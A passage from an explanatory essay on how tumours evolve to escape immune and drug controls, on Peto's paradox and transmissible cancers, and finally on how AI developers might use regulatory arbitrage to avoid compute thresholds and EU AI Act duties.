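- In tumours that had lost a whole set, more of the later neoantigens were predicted to bind the lost versions than the remaining ones. In one extreme case, this was true of 92% of 1,220 mutations.

The matching losses are suggestive, but there are few of them. If each of the four tumours had lost one parent's set on only two branches, and either set was equally likely to be lost, all four would match by chance one time in 16. The excess of small deletions is stronger evidence because it comes from the whole group of tumours. The excess of neoantigens binding the lost versions suggests how the loss could help a tumour, since cells carrying certain mutations can survive and multiply once T cells can no longer detect those mutations.

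McGranahan and colleagues also examined 37 lung tumours that had spread to the brain. Seven patients had HLA loss only in the brain tumour and one had it only in the lung tumour. This is consistent with HLA loss helping cells spread or survive elsewhere, although the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

#### Silencing HLA without deleting it

A tumour can also reduce HLA display while keeping the genes. *MHC Hammer reveals genetic and non-genetic HLA disruption in cancer evolution* (Puttick, Jones and colleagues, 2024) measured how active each HLA version was in a larger group of lung cancer patients, some of them from the 2017 study. Many tumours had reduced the activity of at least one version without losing it.

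| Finding | Lung adenocarcinoma | Lung squamous cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|
| HLA loss, 2017 study | 17 of 59 (29%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| HLA loss, 2024 study | 75 of 235 (32%) | 76 of 132 (58%) |
| Reduced activity not caused by loss, 2024 | 30 of 49 (61%) | 22 of 29 (76%) |
| Neither loss nor reduced activity, 2024 | 13 of 49 (27%) | 2 of 29 (7%) |

The figures for activity come from fewer patients because the researchers needed normal tissue from beside each tumour for comparison. The two versions of an HLA gene often differ in activity even in healthy lungs, so without the comparison they could easily have mistaken ordinary variation for escape.

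Cells can also disrupt HLA by splicing its RNA differently, which may produce a molecule that cannot display fragments properly. In 31% of adenocarcinomas and 11% of squamous tumours, some unusual splicing was more common in the tumour than in nearby normal tissue. But 97% of healthy lung samples also had at least one unusual HLA splice, and some splices were less common in tumours than in normal tissue.

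The evidence for selection is weaker for reduced HLA activity than for deletions. Cells make more HLA in response to interferon gamma, a signal that immune cells release, and lung tumour samples with reduced HLA activity also had less activity of the interferon gamma gene. Some of these samples may therefore have had low HLA because few T cells were present. Still, different parts of the same tumour sometimes disrupted the same HLA version in different ways, as expected if losing that version was an advantage.

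### Drugs as an added suppressor

Treatment adds a suppressor that the body did not evolve, and tumours can escape it in similar ways. McGranahan and colleagues cite an earlier patient who received T cells that recognised a mutant KRAS fragment, but only when one particular HLA version displayed it. One tumour that resisted the treatment had lost that HLA version.

Drug resistance often evolves because a tumour already contains a few cells that the drug does not kill. Doctors usually give patients the highest dose they can tolerate and continue until the cancer starts growing again. If the drug cannot kill every cell, this approach kills the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones with more space and nutrients, an effect ecologists call competitive release.

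Blocking one mechanism of drug resistance has rarely stopped tumours from resisting treatment, because their cells usually have others. Some cancer cells pump drugs out, but Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) write in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* that attempts to block these pumps during chemotherapy improved outcomes little or not at all. Some cells can survive without a new mutation by temporarily becoming dormant, and their descendants may later evolve lasting resistance.

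Another strategy, called an "evolutionary double bind", uses two drugs. The first selects for cells that resist it but are unusually vulnerable to the second.

#### How adaptive therapy works

Adaptive therapy aims to control a tumour that cannot be cured. Doctors treat the tumour until it shrinks by a certain amount, then stop while many drug-sensitive cells are still alive. These cells grow back and compete with the resistant ones, so the drug should still work when treatment resumes.

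Zhang and colleagues tested this with abiraterone, a drug for prostate cancer. Testosterone drives prostate cancer, so doctors usually start by stopping the testicles from making it. Some tumours keep growing because some of their cells make their own testosterone. Abiraterone blocks an enzyme these cells need to make it. Other cells use the testosterone without making any, so the drug harms them too. A third kind is resistant because it doesn't need testosterone.

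The researchers' model combines the first two kinds into one sensitive population, *S*, which competes with a resistant population, *R*. The tumour's environment can support 10,000 units of either kind. At any moment, resistant cells grow at their maximum rate multiplied by

1 − (*R* + *αS*) ÷ 10,000.

Here α measures how strongly a sensitive cell holds back resistant cells, relative to how strongly resistant cells hold back each other. In the model, abiraterone cuts the number of sensitive cells the environment can support from 10,000 to 1,000 but does not directly affect resistant cells.

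Suppose a tumour has 100 units of resistant cells. The table shows their growth as a share of the maximum.

| Sensitive cells | *α* = 1 | *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (during a break from treatment) | 39% | −21% |
| 1,000 (after long treatment) | 89% | 79% |

When α is 1, a break from treatment slows the growth of resistant cells but does not stop it, so the drug will eventually fail. When α is 2, resistant cells decline during the break, and repeated cycles could control them for much longer. In either case, long treatment removes most of the benefit of a break.

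Adaptive therapy therefore works best if resistance puts cells at a disadvantage when the drug is absent. Similarly, in the virus model described earlier, defective particles kept the virus suppressed when escaping them greatly slowed its growth. Zhang and colleagues argue that resistant prostate cancer cells must be less fit without the drug, because they were in the minority before treatment. But resistant cells could also have been rare because they had arisen recently.

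#### The abiraterone trial

The trial enrolled 17 men whose level of PSA, a blood protein that roughly tracks the amount of prostate cancer, had at least halved on abiraterone. They stopped taking the drug until PSA returned to its original level, restarted it until PSA had halved again, and repeated the cycle. For comparison, the researchers used medical records to find 16 similar men at the same hospital who had taken the drug continuously.

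| Outcome | Adaptive treatment | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Alive at the time of the report | 7 of 17 | 0 of 16 |

The men in the adaptive group spent an average of 46% of their time in the trial off the drug. Four were still cycling on and off it after 53 to 70 months, and their cancer had not progressed.

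Fitting the model to these results suggested that sensitive cells had a competitive advantage over resistant ones two to three times as large as the researchers had assumed before the trial. In simulations of the four men still cycling on and off treatment, repeated breaks reduced the number of resistant cells. These estimates assume that PSA levels reflect the number of cancer cells and that sensitive and resistant cells release similar amounts of PSA.

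#### Criticisms and later trials

The differences in outcome are large, but the men were not randomly assigned to treatments. Men in the comparison group had chosen continuous treatment, and they may have differed from the others in ways that affected survival. The groups had similar PSA levels and tumour grades before treatment, but with so few men, other differences could easily have gone unnoticed. Men in the adaptive group also had more frequent PSA tests.

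The definition of progression probably favoured adaptive treatment. If a scan showed that the cancer had grown while a man was off abiraterone, he restarted the drug and could return to the cycles if the tumour responded. Growth ended his time in the trial only if it happened while he was taking the drug. Men on continuous treatment took no breaks, so they had no such second chance. The definition cannot explain the difference in survival, because survival does not depend on it.

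The researchers first reported the trial in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (2017). H. Mistry raised three concerns about how they analysed and reported it, and they replied in *Response to Mistry* (2021).

Earlier randomised trials of intermittent therapy, a similar idea, found no advantage over continuous treatment. They tested a different hormone treatment in men whose cancer still responded to lower testosterone. Zhang and colleagues blame the trials' design. The men took the drug for eight months before their first break, and could stop only if their PSA had fallen below 4 nanograms per millilitre. In simulations, this design nearly wiped out the sensitive cells, leaving too few to compete with the resistant ones. The explanation fits the model, but the researchers developed it after the results were known, so it still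 needs to be tested separately.

A randomised trial, ANZUP's *ANZadapt*, is comparing adaptive with continuous treatment, using abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. Half of the men receive each approach. FindATrial's *Comparing treatment strategies for advanced prostate cancer* lists a planned enrolment of 168, about five times the number in the earlier comparison. The trial was in follow-up as of August 2026. Because the trial assigns treatments at random, it can test whether the breaks themselves help men live longer.

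## Whether cancer is an arms race across generations

When a man dies of a prostate cancer that no longer responds to abiraterone, the resistant cells die with him. The next patient's tumour starts from ordinary cells and has to evolve its own resistance to the drug, just as every tumour has to evolve its own ways to overcome p53, competing neighbouring cells and T cells. But a mutation that improves one of the body's defences can pass from parent to child for millions of years.

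Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025), in *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, conclude that only selection among organisms shapes how susceptible a species is to cancer, because cancer cells rarely reach the next generation. A tumour inherits none of the adaptations that earlier tumours evolved, so ordinary cancers cannot escalate as the viruses and droplet RNAs did.

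Host defences could still have improved. When a lineage evolves larger bodies or longer lives, its cells have more chances to turn cancerous, so selection should favour better protection, at least against cancers that harm animals before they finish reproducing.

### Peto's paradox

The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out in the 1970s that people have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet do not get vastly more cancer. Suppose that each cell has the same small probability *p* of starting a cancer during an animal's life. An animal with *C* cells then has a probability of

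1 − (1 − *p*)^*C*

of getting at least one. Simons (2025), in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, illustrates this with *p* set at one in a million. The formula gives a risk of 1% for an animal with 10,000 cells, 63% for one with a million and 95% for one with three million. While the risk is small, it rises almost in proportion to the number of cells.

If 1% of mice got cancer, an animal with 1,000 times as many cells would have a risk of 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. Even if only 0.1% of mice did, the larger animal's risk would be 63%.

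Lifespan should affect cancer risk even more than body size does. The frequency of many cancers rises with roughly the sixth power of age, because a cell typically needs five or six mutations to become cancerous. In *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, Lynch (2025) therefore approximates a species' intrinsic risk as body size multiplied by the sixth power of lifespan. By this approximation, doubling lifespan multiplies the risk by 64, while doubling body size only doubles it.

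Lynch applies this to elephants and their small relatives, rock hyraxes, which both have a cancer prevalence of about 4.5%. An elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much as a hyrax, and its longer life should raise its risk another 1,000-fold. An elephant must then be over a million times less susceptible than its size and lifespan suggest. (Lynch's printed figure is about 13 million, but the weights and lifespans behind it give about 1.4 million.)

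Within a species, cancer does become more common with size, as expected. Taller people get more cancer than shorter people, and larger dogs get more than smaller dogs. Members of a species have broadly similar defences, so the different pattern between species is a reason to suspect that their defences differ.

### The dispute over larger animals

Many biologists came to describe Peto's paradox as the lack of any link between body size and cancer across species. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) tested that version in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, using post-mortem records from 263 species (90 mammals, 79 birds, 63 lizards and snakes, and 31 amphibians). They removed 11 outlying species, and their model accounted for the number of animals examined in each species and the tendency of related species to be alike.

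Larger species had more cancer in all four groups. For birds and mammals, the slope of malignant tumours on body mass, on logarithmic scales, was 0.126 (95% interval 0.029 to 0.221). If cancer rose in proportion to cell number, the slope would be close to 1 as long as cancer stayed rare. At the measured slope, a species 1,000 times heavier has about 2.4 times as much cancer (95% interval 1.2 to 4.6).

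In *Paradoxical indeed*, Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied that this small rise supports the paradox, because Peto had predicted an enormous one. Simons made the same objection and read the result as an increase from about 2.5% to 7% over a roughly 3,000-fold range of body mass. If cancer risk rose in strict proportion to body mass, practically every animal at the upper end of that range would get cancer.

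The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Butler and colleagues also conclude that large birds and mammals have evolved better control of cell growth. They estimated how fast each lineage's body size had evolved and found less cancer where it had evolved quickly. For the Asian elephant, fast evolution was associated with a 56% reduction in predicted cancer prevalence, to the level expected of an animal a tenth of its size.

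Compton and colleagues object that a lineage that shrank quickly scores as high on this measure as one that grew quickly. A shrinking lineage might keep strong defences from its larger ancestors, while a growing one might need time to evolve them.

#### Counts or proportions

Compton, Boddy and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*, argued that the statistical model was flawed because it predicted the number of tumours in each species instead of the proportion of animals with tumours. They said it made body size add a fixed number of cancers however many animals pathologists had examined. With their own method, they found no link between the rate at which body size evolved and malignant tumours in birds or mammals.

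In *Reply to Compton et al*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with a model designed for proportions and got similar results. The criticism about fixed numbers also seems mistaken, because this kind of count model multiplies the expected number of tumours instead of adding to it. The table compares the slopes for birds and mammals.

| Prediction or analysis | Slope | Increase in cancer for 1,000 times the mass |
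|---|---|---|
| Risk proportional to cell number | 1 | 1,000-fold, while cancer is rare |
| Butler and colleagues, 2025, body mass alone | 0.126 | 2.4-fold |
| The same, allowing for how fast size evolved | 0.158 | 3.0-fold |
| Butler and colleagues, 2026, tumour counts | 0.172 | 3.3-fold |
| Butler and colleagues, 2026, proportions | 0.193 | 3.8-fold |

Whether the slope differs from zero depends on the model, but no model puts it near 1. Accounting for how fast size evolved also closes very little of the gap, so the rate of size evolution can explain only a small part of whatever protects large animals.

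#### How much the records can show

In *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) reanalysed seven datasets from four earlier studies, using a Bayesian model that treats each animal as having a tumour or not. Malignant tumours were more common in heavier species among amphibians and in a dataset of 102 mammal species. A dataset of 37 mammal species showed no link with body mass, and neither did the data on birds or reptiles. In a third mammal dataset, which recorded only deaths from cancer, heavier species were slightly less likely to die of it.

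Most species in these datasets have only a few dozen post-mortem examinations. To see how much this matters, Dujon and colleagues kept each species' observed prevalence but shuffled the sample sizes among species 50 times. The link between mass and malignant tumours in the larger mammal dataset was significant in 42 of the 50 runs. In birds, it was significant in 8 runs for one dataset and 12 for the other. The negative link between mass and cancer deaths in mammals held in 45 runs for one measure of mortality and 30 for the other.

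Tumours and deaths could follow different patterns because a tumour may have to grow larger to kill a larger animal, or because zoos may take better care of elephants than of mice. Captivity could also raise cancer rates above those in the wild. Dujon and colleagues conclude that the records cannot yet settle the paradox, although they expect that better data will show large species getting less cancer than their cell numbers predict.

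### Whether the gap means better defences

Large animals could have less cancer than predicted partly because their cells work more slowly. In Erten, Tollis and Kokko (2025), in *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences*, a cell becomes cancerous after a fixed number of steps, three in the main examples. If *N* is the number of cells, *k* the rate of each step and *t* the animal's age, the risk while cancer is rare is approximately

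*N* × (*kt*)³.

In one version of the model, *k* is assumed to fall with metabolic rate, in proportion to body mass to the power −0.3. Each step then happens about one-eighth as fast in an animal 1,000 times heavier. Cubing an eighth gives roughly 1/500, which reduces the expected 1,000-fold increase in risk to about twofold at the same age. If the larger animal also lives three times as long, its lifetime risk rises another 27-fold, to about 54 times the smaller animal's. That is still far more than the observed three- or fourfold increase, but closer to it than 1,000-fold. The result depends heavily on the number of steps and on the assumed link between metabolism and cancer.

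Peto's paradox is therefore indirect evidence for better defences. To make a stronger case, researchers would need to identify a particular defence and show that it reduces cancer and that selection favoured it for that reason.

#### The elephant's extra copies of *TP53*

Elephants are the best-known candidate for an arms race with cancer across generations. Researchers have reported as many as 20 copies of *TP53* in the elephant genome, compared with two in people. The number increased as the elephant's ancestors became larger, and elephant cells with damaged DNA self-destruct unusually readily. These findings suggest that natural selection favoured extra copies because they protected larger bodies from cancer.

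Matthews, Nikoonejad Fard and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Gene Copy Number in Cancer-Related Pathways Is Associated With Cancer Prevalence*, give reasons for doubt. Many of the extra copies do not encode proteins, so they cannot simply act as spares for the original gene. Other large, long-lived mammals do not have them. The researchers also counted the copies of every protein-coding gene in 94 mammals and found no gene whose copy number was associated with body size or lifespan after correcting for the number of tests. A less strict test of groups of genes did find hints of a link with DNA repair.

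This survey is more informative about mammals in general than about elephants, because it tested for a pattern across many lineages, and a change that helped only one of them would barely show up. It also left out gene copies that do not encode proteins, although these might still affect how a cell responds to damage. *Insights into a long life without cancer*, a 2026 commentary on the bowhead whale, similarly predicts that long-lived animals rely on several connected mechanisms instead of a single dominant one.

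Elephants may not be especially resistant to cancer. Butler and colleagues found a lower rate of malignant cancer in Asian elephants than their size predicts, but not an exceptionally low one. Compton and colleagues cite studies that found tumours of some kind in about 41% of Asian elephants and malignant ones in 0.4% to 14.6%. Because that range is so wide, the species' cancer rate is weak evidence for any particular defence.

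#### A by-product of keeping the body in repair

A more basic objection is that extra copies could reduce cancer without having evolved to do so. In *The Elephant and the Spandrel*, Compton, Ågren and colleagues (2024) propose that selection favoured better maintenance of the whole body, and that lower cancer rates followed as a by-product. Biologists call such a by-product a spandrel, after the architectural term for the space left over beside an arch.

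The gene for p53 has many functions besides preventing tumours. It contributes to development in mice and zebrafish and to regeneration in flatworms, and it removes damaged reproductive cells in flies and nematodes. Related genes exist in choanoflagellates, the single-celled organisms closest to animals. Two other genes that suppress human tumours, *Rb* and *BRCA1*, have relatives in plants, which cancer harms much less because plant cells cannot migrate and plants have no vital organs.

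The objection also applies to size. Building an elephant takes far more cell divisions than building a mouse, so mutations would disrupt a large animal's development long before most cancers appeared. A lineage evolving larger bodies would need better control of DNA damage even if tumours were harmless.

Compton and colleagues make a stronger case about why p53 exists than about why elephants have so many copies of its gene. p53's other roles do not rule out cancer as one of the pressures that favoured duplication. Both explanations predict that copies should accumulate as species evolve larger bodies, so the timing of the duplications does not distinguish them. Evidence that the extra copies improve growth or fertility in young elephants would support the maintenance account, while evidence that they only prevent tumours would support the original claim. Until someone tests this, the copies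 are at best a plausible adaptation to cancer.

Zachary Compton is the first author of both this argument and the 2025 reply that large animals must have evolved defences against cancer. The two positions are compatible if "defence" means anything that reduces cancer, even if selection favoured it for another reason.

### From dinosaurs to birds

If large bodies favour strong defences against cancer, a lineage that shrinks may end up with more protection than it needs. Birds could be an example. They descend from much larger dinosaurs, and they live longer and seem to get less cancer than mammals of similar size.

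Erten and colleagues simulated this history over 240 million years. Their dinosaur lineage starts at 221 kilograms, shrinks to 0.8 kilograms by 163 million years ago and then stays the same size. A defence slows each step towards cancer but also slows the animal's reproduction. Small animals have fewer cells at risk and are more likely to die of something else first, so they usually gain less from such a defence.

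The outcome depended on how often mutations affected the defence. When they were frequent and the defence reduced reproduction, the defence weakened as the animals shrank, much as suppressors with nothing to suppress declined in Rood and Freedberg's simulations. When mutations were rare enough, none became established, and the small animals kept the defences of a large dinosaur. They lived longer and seldom died of cancer, but left fewer offspring than they would have with weaker protection.

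Flight changed the calculation because Erten and colleagues assumed that it cut deaths from predators and other outside causes to a third, so more birds lived long enough to benefit from protection against cancer. If small animals' higher metabolism also sped up each step their cells took towards cancer, the best level of defence for a flying bird was close to that of its large ancestor.

This simulation doesn't show that any living bird has a dinosaur's defences. Birds could have kept them, lost and regained them, or evolved new ones. To find out, biologists would have to identify the mechanisms in birds and trace when they arose. The model does show that a host lineage can, in principle, carry a defence for more than 160 million years after the need that produced it has changed, whereas ordinary tumours leave nothing comparable.

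### Tumours that outlive their hosts

Unlike ordinary tumours, a few cancers outlive the animal in which they began because living cancer cells pass from one animal to another. The tumour lineage and the host species can then both adapt over many generations.

The oldest well-known transmissible cancer affects dogs, which spread it mainly by mating. All its cells descend from one dog that lived thousands of years ago. While the tumour grows, its cells display few of the molecules that correspond to human HLA, which helps them survive in unrelated dogs. In many dogs the immune system eventually responds and the tumour shrinks.

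Tasmanian devils have two separate transmissible cancers, which biologists first saw in 1996 and 2014. Devils spread both by biting one another's faces. Cells of the older cancer still have the genes for the devils' equivalent of HLA but display almost none of it, and interferon gamma can restore the display. Some human lung tumours also reduce HLA activity without losing the genes, but that change is lost when the patient dies. In the older devil cancer, the change passes from host to host with the tumour cells, which has helped the same lineage kill most of the devils in many areas.

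The devils may be adapting as well. In three populations, the same regions of the genome changed within about four to six generations of the disease's arrival, and some genes in those regions have roles in immunity or cancer. Gene frequencies can shift by chance when a population crashes, but chance is less likely to produce the same shift in three populations. A few animals have also recovered from the disease.

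Clams, mussels and cockles catch leukaemia-like cancers from cells that drift through seawater. Some of these cancer lineages have moved from one species into another, as transposable elements do. Such cancers trap p53, which shows how their cells get past one control. But that change could have arisen in the first diseased animal, so it is not evidence that the cancer went on adapting to its hosts. The evidence that shellfish have adapted in return is weaker than the evidence that Tasmanian devils have.

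Transmissible cancers therefore meet the basic condition for an arms race, and the devils provide evidence of a first response by the host. To show a full cycle, researchers would need to find tumours that had evolved to overcome the devils' new resistance.

### Whether cancer cells are cheats

Biologists who describe cancer cells as cheats usually see cancer as multilevel selection, in which selection among cells favours tumours and selection among organisms opposes them. That description may be wrong if tumours are an evolutionary dead end because they die with the patient, as Gardner (2024) points out in *Multilevel Selection and Cancer*.

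Gardner's formal argument uses reproductive value, the share that a class of individuals contributes to distant future generations. Let ε be the reproductive value of ordinary body cells and 1 − ε that of the germline. Total selection is then

(1 − ε)(*B*₁ + *W*₁) + ε(*B*₂ + *W*₂).

*B* is selection between organisms and *W* is selection within them, with the subscript 1 for the germline and 2 for the body cells. A tumour's success at outgrowing its neighbours is part of *W*₂, which contributes nothing when ε is zero, however large it is. A meiotic driver's success is part of *W*₁, which counts almost fully. By this standard, a driver creates a real conflict between levels of selection, but an ordinary tumour does not. Gardner accepts that ε is slightly above zero, because any tumour might conceivably become transmissible, but considers the difference negligible.

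Okasha (2021), in *Cancer and the Levels of Selection*, calls arguments of this kind powerful but tries to defend the idea of conflict by appealing to evolutionary history. On one theory of how multicellular life began, bodies evolved controls on their cells because cell lineages inside early organisms competed with one another. Another theory treats cancer as a return to an ancestral, single-celled way of life. If either is right, today's tumours reflect a conflict that once affected which cells reached the next generation.

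That defence depends on a disputed history. *The Elephant and the Spandrel* suggests instead that early controls on cells served to keep the whole body working, and that suppressing cheats was only part of this. The dead-end argument is also weaker for the many organisms that, as Howe and colleagues point out, do not separate reproductive cells from the rest of the body, because in them ε need not be close to zero.

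Okasha's reply to Gardner also compares tumours with species. Most species die out without producing new ones, yet selection plainly occurs among their members while they exist. Gardner accepts this, and agrees that selection can occur among a tumour's cells without affecting the long-term evolution of the host population. Okasha answers that Gardner had denied this in 2015, so part of the dispute may be over what the word "selection" covers.

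Laplane and colleagues keep both points by counting cells and organisms as units of selection but treating the two levels as acting independently on susceptibility to cancer, because the host's offspring don't inherit the results of selection among cells. This fits the evidence better than the view that the two levels simply oppose each other. For example, selection among a patient's ancestors explains why the patient has HLA, which a lung tumour then loses through selection among cells inside the patient.

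#### How well tumours fit the theory of natural selection

Other critics doubt how much selection explains even inside a single tumour. Germain (2012), in *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations*, argues that cancer cells meet the minimum requirements for natural selection but are not a typical case of it. Bertolaso and Dieli add that a cell's behaviour depends heavily on the tissue around it, and that some stages of cancer have little to do with genetic change. They also wrote in 2017 that selection for tumour-like traits in precancerous cells had proved hard to demonstrate. The later experiments on mutant clones in the mouse oesophagus weaken that last objection, since changing the competitors around early tumours changed the outcome. They leave the point about context intact, because the cells' survival depended on their neighbours.

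Cooperation inside tumours further complicates the word "cheat", because a cell that releases a growth factor can cheat the body while helping the tumour. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* describes brain tumours in which cells with a mutant growth receptor release signals that make neighbours without the mutation divide faster. One kind of breast tumour needed two groups of cells to grow fully, because one group relied on a growth factor that the other produced. Such help may be a side effect of each cell's own activity, so it need not have evolved for the neighbours' benefit.

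## How AI developers can avoid falling under a rule

Genes and tumour cells get past a control only when a useful mutation happens to arise, but a company can read a rule before it takes effect and plan around it. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a stricter rule does not apply to it. An AI developer can choose where to act, for example by launching a product only outside the European Union. It can adjust the activity itself, for example by training a model with slightly less computation than the amount that triggers a legal duty. It can also describe a project as research if research is exempt.

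Such choices are often legal. The economist Edward Kane, who studied them in banking, distinguishes avoidance from evasion. An avoider follows the wording of a rule but defeats at least part of its purpose, while an evader breaks the rule.

### Kane's regulatory dialectic

Kane (2013), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, describes regulation as a dialectic in which each solution restarts the conflict. A regulator makes a rule, firms find ways round it, and the regulator responds with a new rule that firms then try to avoid. Firms also lobby while officials are writing the rules, so some loopholes are there from the start.

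Kane gives the example of deposit insurance, which the US government provides at each bank only up to a limit. A network called CDARS divided large deposits among many banks so that each part stayed below the limit, which let a depositor insure up to $50 million. More than 3,000 institutions had joined by the time Kane wrote. Kane concluded that regulators are reluctant to reverse an innovation once many firms use it, so a loophole can become permanent if nobody closes it early.

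Firms usually avoid a rule quickly, while regulators take a long time to replace it. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, attributed this to bank managers adapting more efficiently than the agencies that supervised them. Fast technological change widens the gap and can make the rules ineffective. But Kane proposed the difference in speed as a hypothesis to explain US banking in the 1960s and 1970s, so applying it to AI requires separate evidence.

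### The game between governments and companies

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game with three main steps. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies decide whether to comply or evade, which here includes legal avoidance. The government then decides whether to tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad. Companies can also leave the market.

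A company's choice at the second step depends on what it expects at the third. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. Suppose a company could avoid the Act by spending €100,000 on a redesign, but would have to comply anyway if regulators closed the gap. If *q* is the probability that they do, avoidance costs an average of

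€100,000 + *q* × €400,000.

This is less than €400,000 as long as *q* is below 75%. The company could therefore gain from using a loophole even if it expects that it will probably lose it. Fines or damage to its reputation would lower the 75% threshold.

When several countries regulate AI, companies can play one government against another. Lancieri and colleagues argue that governments face a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If each country enforces its own rules strictly, companies have fewer places to escape to, but they may need a different product for each market. Shared international rules would reduce both problems, though rivalry between countries makes agreement difficult.

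A company may not need to avoid a rule that it helped to write. In regulatory capture, rules or their enforcement come to serve the regulated industry more than the public. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator, which then failed to enforce EU law against them, and that the French AI company Mistral partly succeeded in shaping EU rules. Capture can be hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion, because regulators often need technical advice from the companies they supervise. Regulators would depend less on that advice if governments built their own expertise.

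### Avoision and the EU AI Act

Legal scholars use "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, for conduct that defeats a law's purpose without clearly breaking it. Yew and colleagues listed ways companies might do this under the AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier AI. They included only methods that comply with the letter of the Act, work against its intent and save the company money, and sorted them by the part of the Act that a company would target.

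| Target | What the company gains | Possible method | Earlier parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Act does not apply | A person outside the EU uses an AI's output to make decisions about people inside it | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals after the EU regulated genetic modification |
| Exemptions | Some or all duties disappear | A company organises commercial work as scientific research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption |
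| Categories | Lighter duties apply | A developer presents a tool for schools as a general-purpose model | Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that it counted as a light truck |

Some of these methods might fail in court. The Act covers foreign AI systems if their output is intended for use in the EU. A company that put a person between the AI and its European customers would have to argue that only the person's decision reached the EU. Google made a similar argument in Illinois, saying that a state privacy law did not apply because its computers were elsewhere. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from within the state.

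Developers could also exploit the open-source exemption. The Act relaxes some duties for developers who release their models openly, because other companies and researchers can then build on them. But a developer could release a model that costs too much for most others to run, or omit the documentation they need. Companies that substantially modify someone else's system can become responsible as its provider, so they may change its behaviour through written instructions instead of retraining it, even if the effect is the same.

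The taxonomy is a list of hypotheses. As of 2025, Yew and colleagues had found little documented avoision under the AI Act, and no court had interpreted the Act. They suggest that the EU clarify its definitions, set technical standards for what counts as open source and consider requiring independent risk assessments.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to an AI model or its developer. Lawmakers measure it in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training begins.

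| Law | Threshold in operations | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The European Commission can also designate models by other criteria | The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
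| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Developers need annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the EU threshold but well below the other two.

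President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set an earlier US threshold, also 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines that order and the EU Act for ways to produce a capable model without crossing their thresholds.

#### Further training

A developer could train a model to just below a computation threshold and then improve it through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected data. The executive order did not specify whether the extra computation counted. This loophole is much narrower in the current laws. The EU Act counts computation used to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning, and California's law also counts later training.

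Counting all fine-tuning has a drawback, because thousands of people make small changes to existing models. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting it only when it exceeds 15% of the original training computation. They derive this figure from an earlier study of how a model's prediction error falls as training increases. Error in that study was roughly proportional to computation raised to the power −0.15, and random variation between models was about 1%. A 2% improvement would therefore be large enough to detect, and achieving it requires multiplying computation by

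0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. However, they cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved some skills with only 0.1% to 1% more computation, so the cut-off could miss important changes. A developer could also deliberately stay under the cut-off by training a model to 99% of the main threshold and then adding another 14% that did not count, finishing about 13% above the threshold.

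#### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" and can acquire much of its ability with far less training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces the computation needed by up to about tenfold, although the results they cite range from a 60% reduction to a fiftyfold one. With a tenfold reduction, a student trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could perform like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵, twice the EU threshold.

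The teacher might be above the threshold, but a developer could keep it private and sell only the student if regulators did not check for unreleased models. The EU Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which may include the teacher's answers, but it does not directly address distillation.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators could apply the full duties to any student model whose teacher model crossed the threshold, or use a threshold ten times lower for distilled models. They propose a similar adjustment for developers who enlarge an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, which can save 20% to 76% of the computation.

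#### More computation at use

A developer can also improve a model's answers by using more computation for each request, for example by having the model make many attempts and choosing the best. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per request can improve answers about as much as a hundredfold increase in training computation. The possible gains are larger in mathematics and coding.

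By one estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would normally use about 10¹¹ to answer a request. If its developer let it use 10¹⁴, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁶, which is ten times the EU threshold, even though its own training used only a tenth of the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend converting the extra computation into an equivalent amount of training and adding it to the total. They thought the cost of each request might discourage developers from using this loophole, but models that do extra computation before they answer have since become common. This recommendation would be hard to enforce because the conversion rate differs between tasks, and a customer may decide how much computation to use long after the developer has released the model.

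#### What to count

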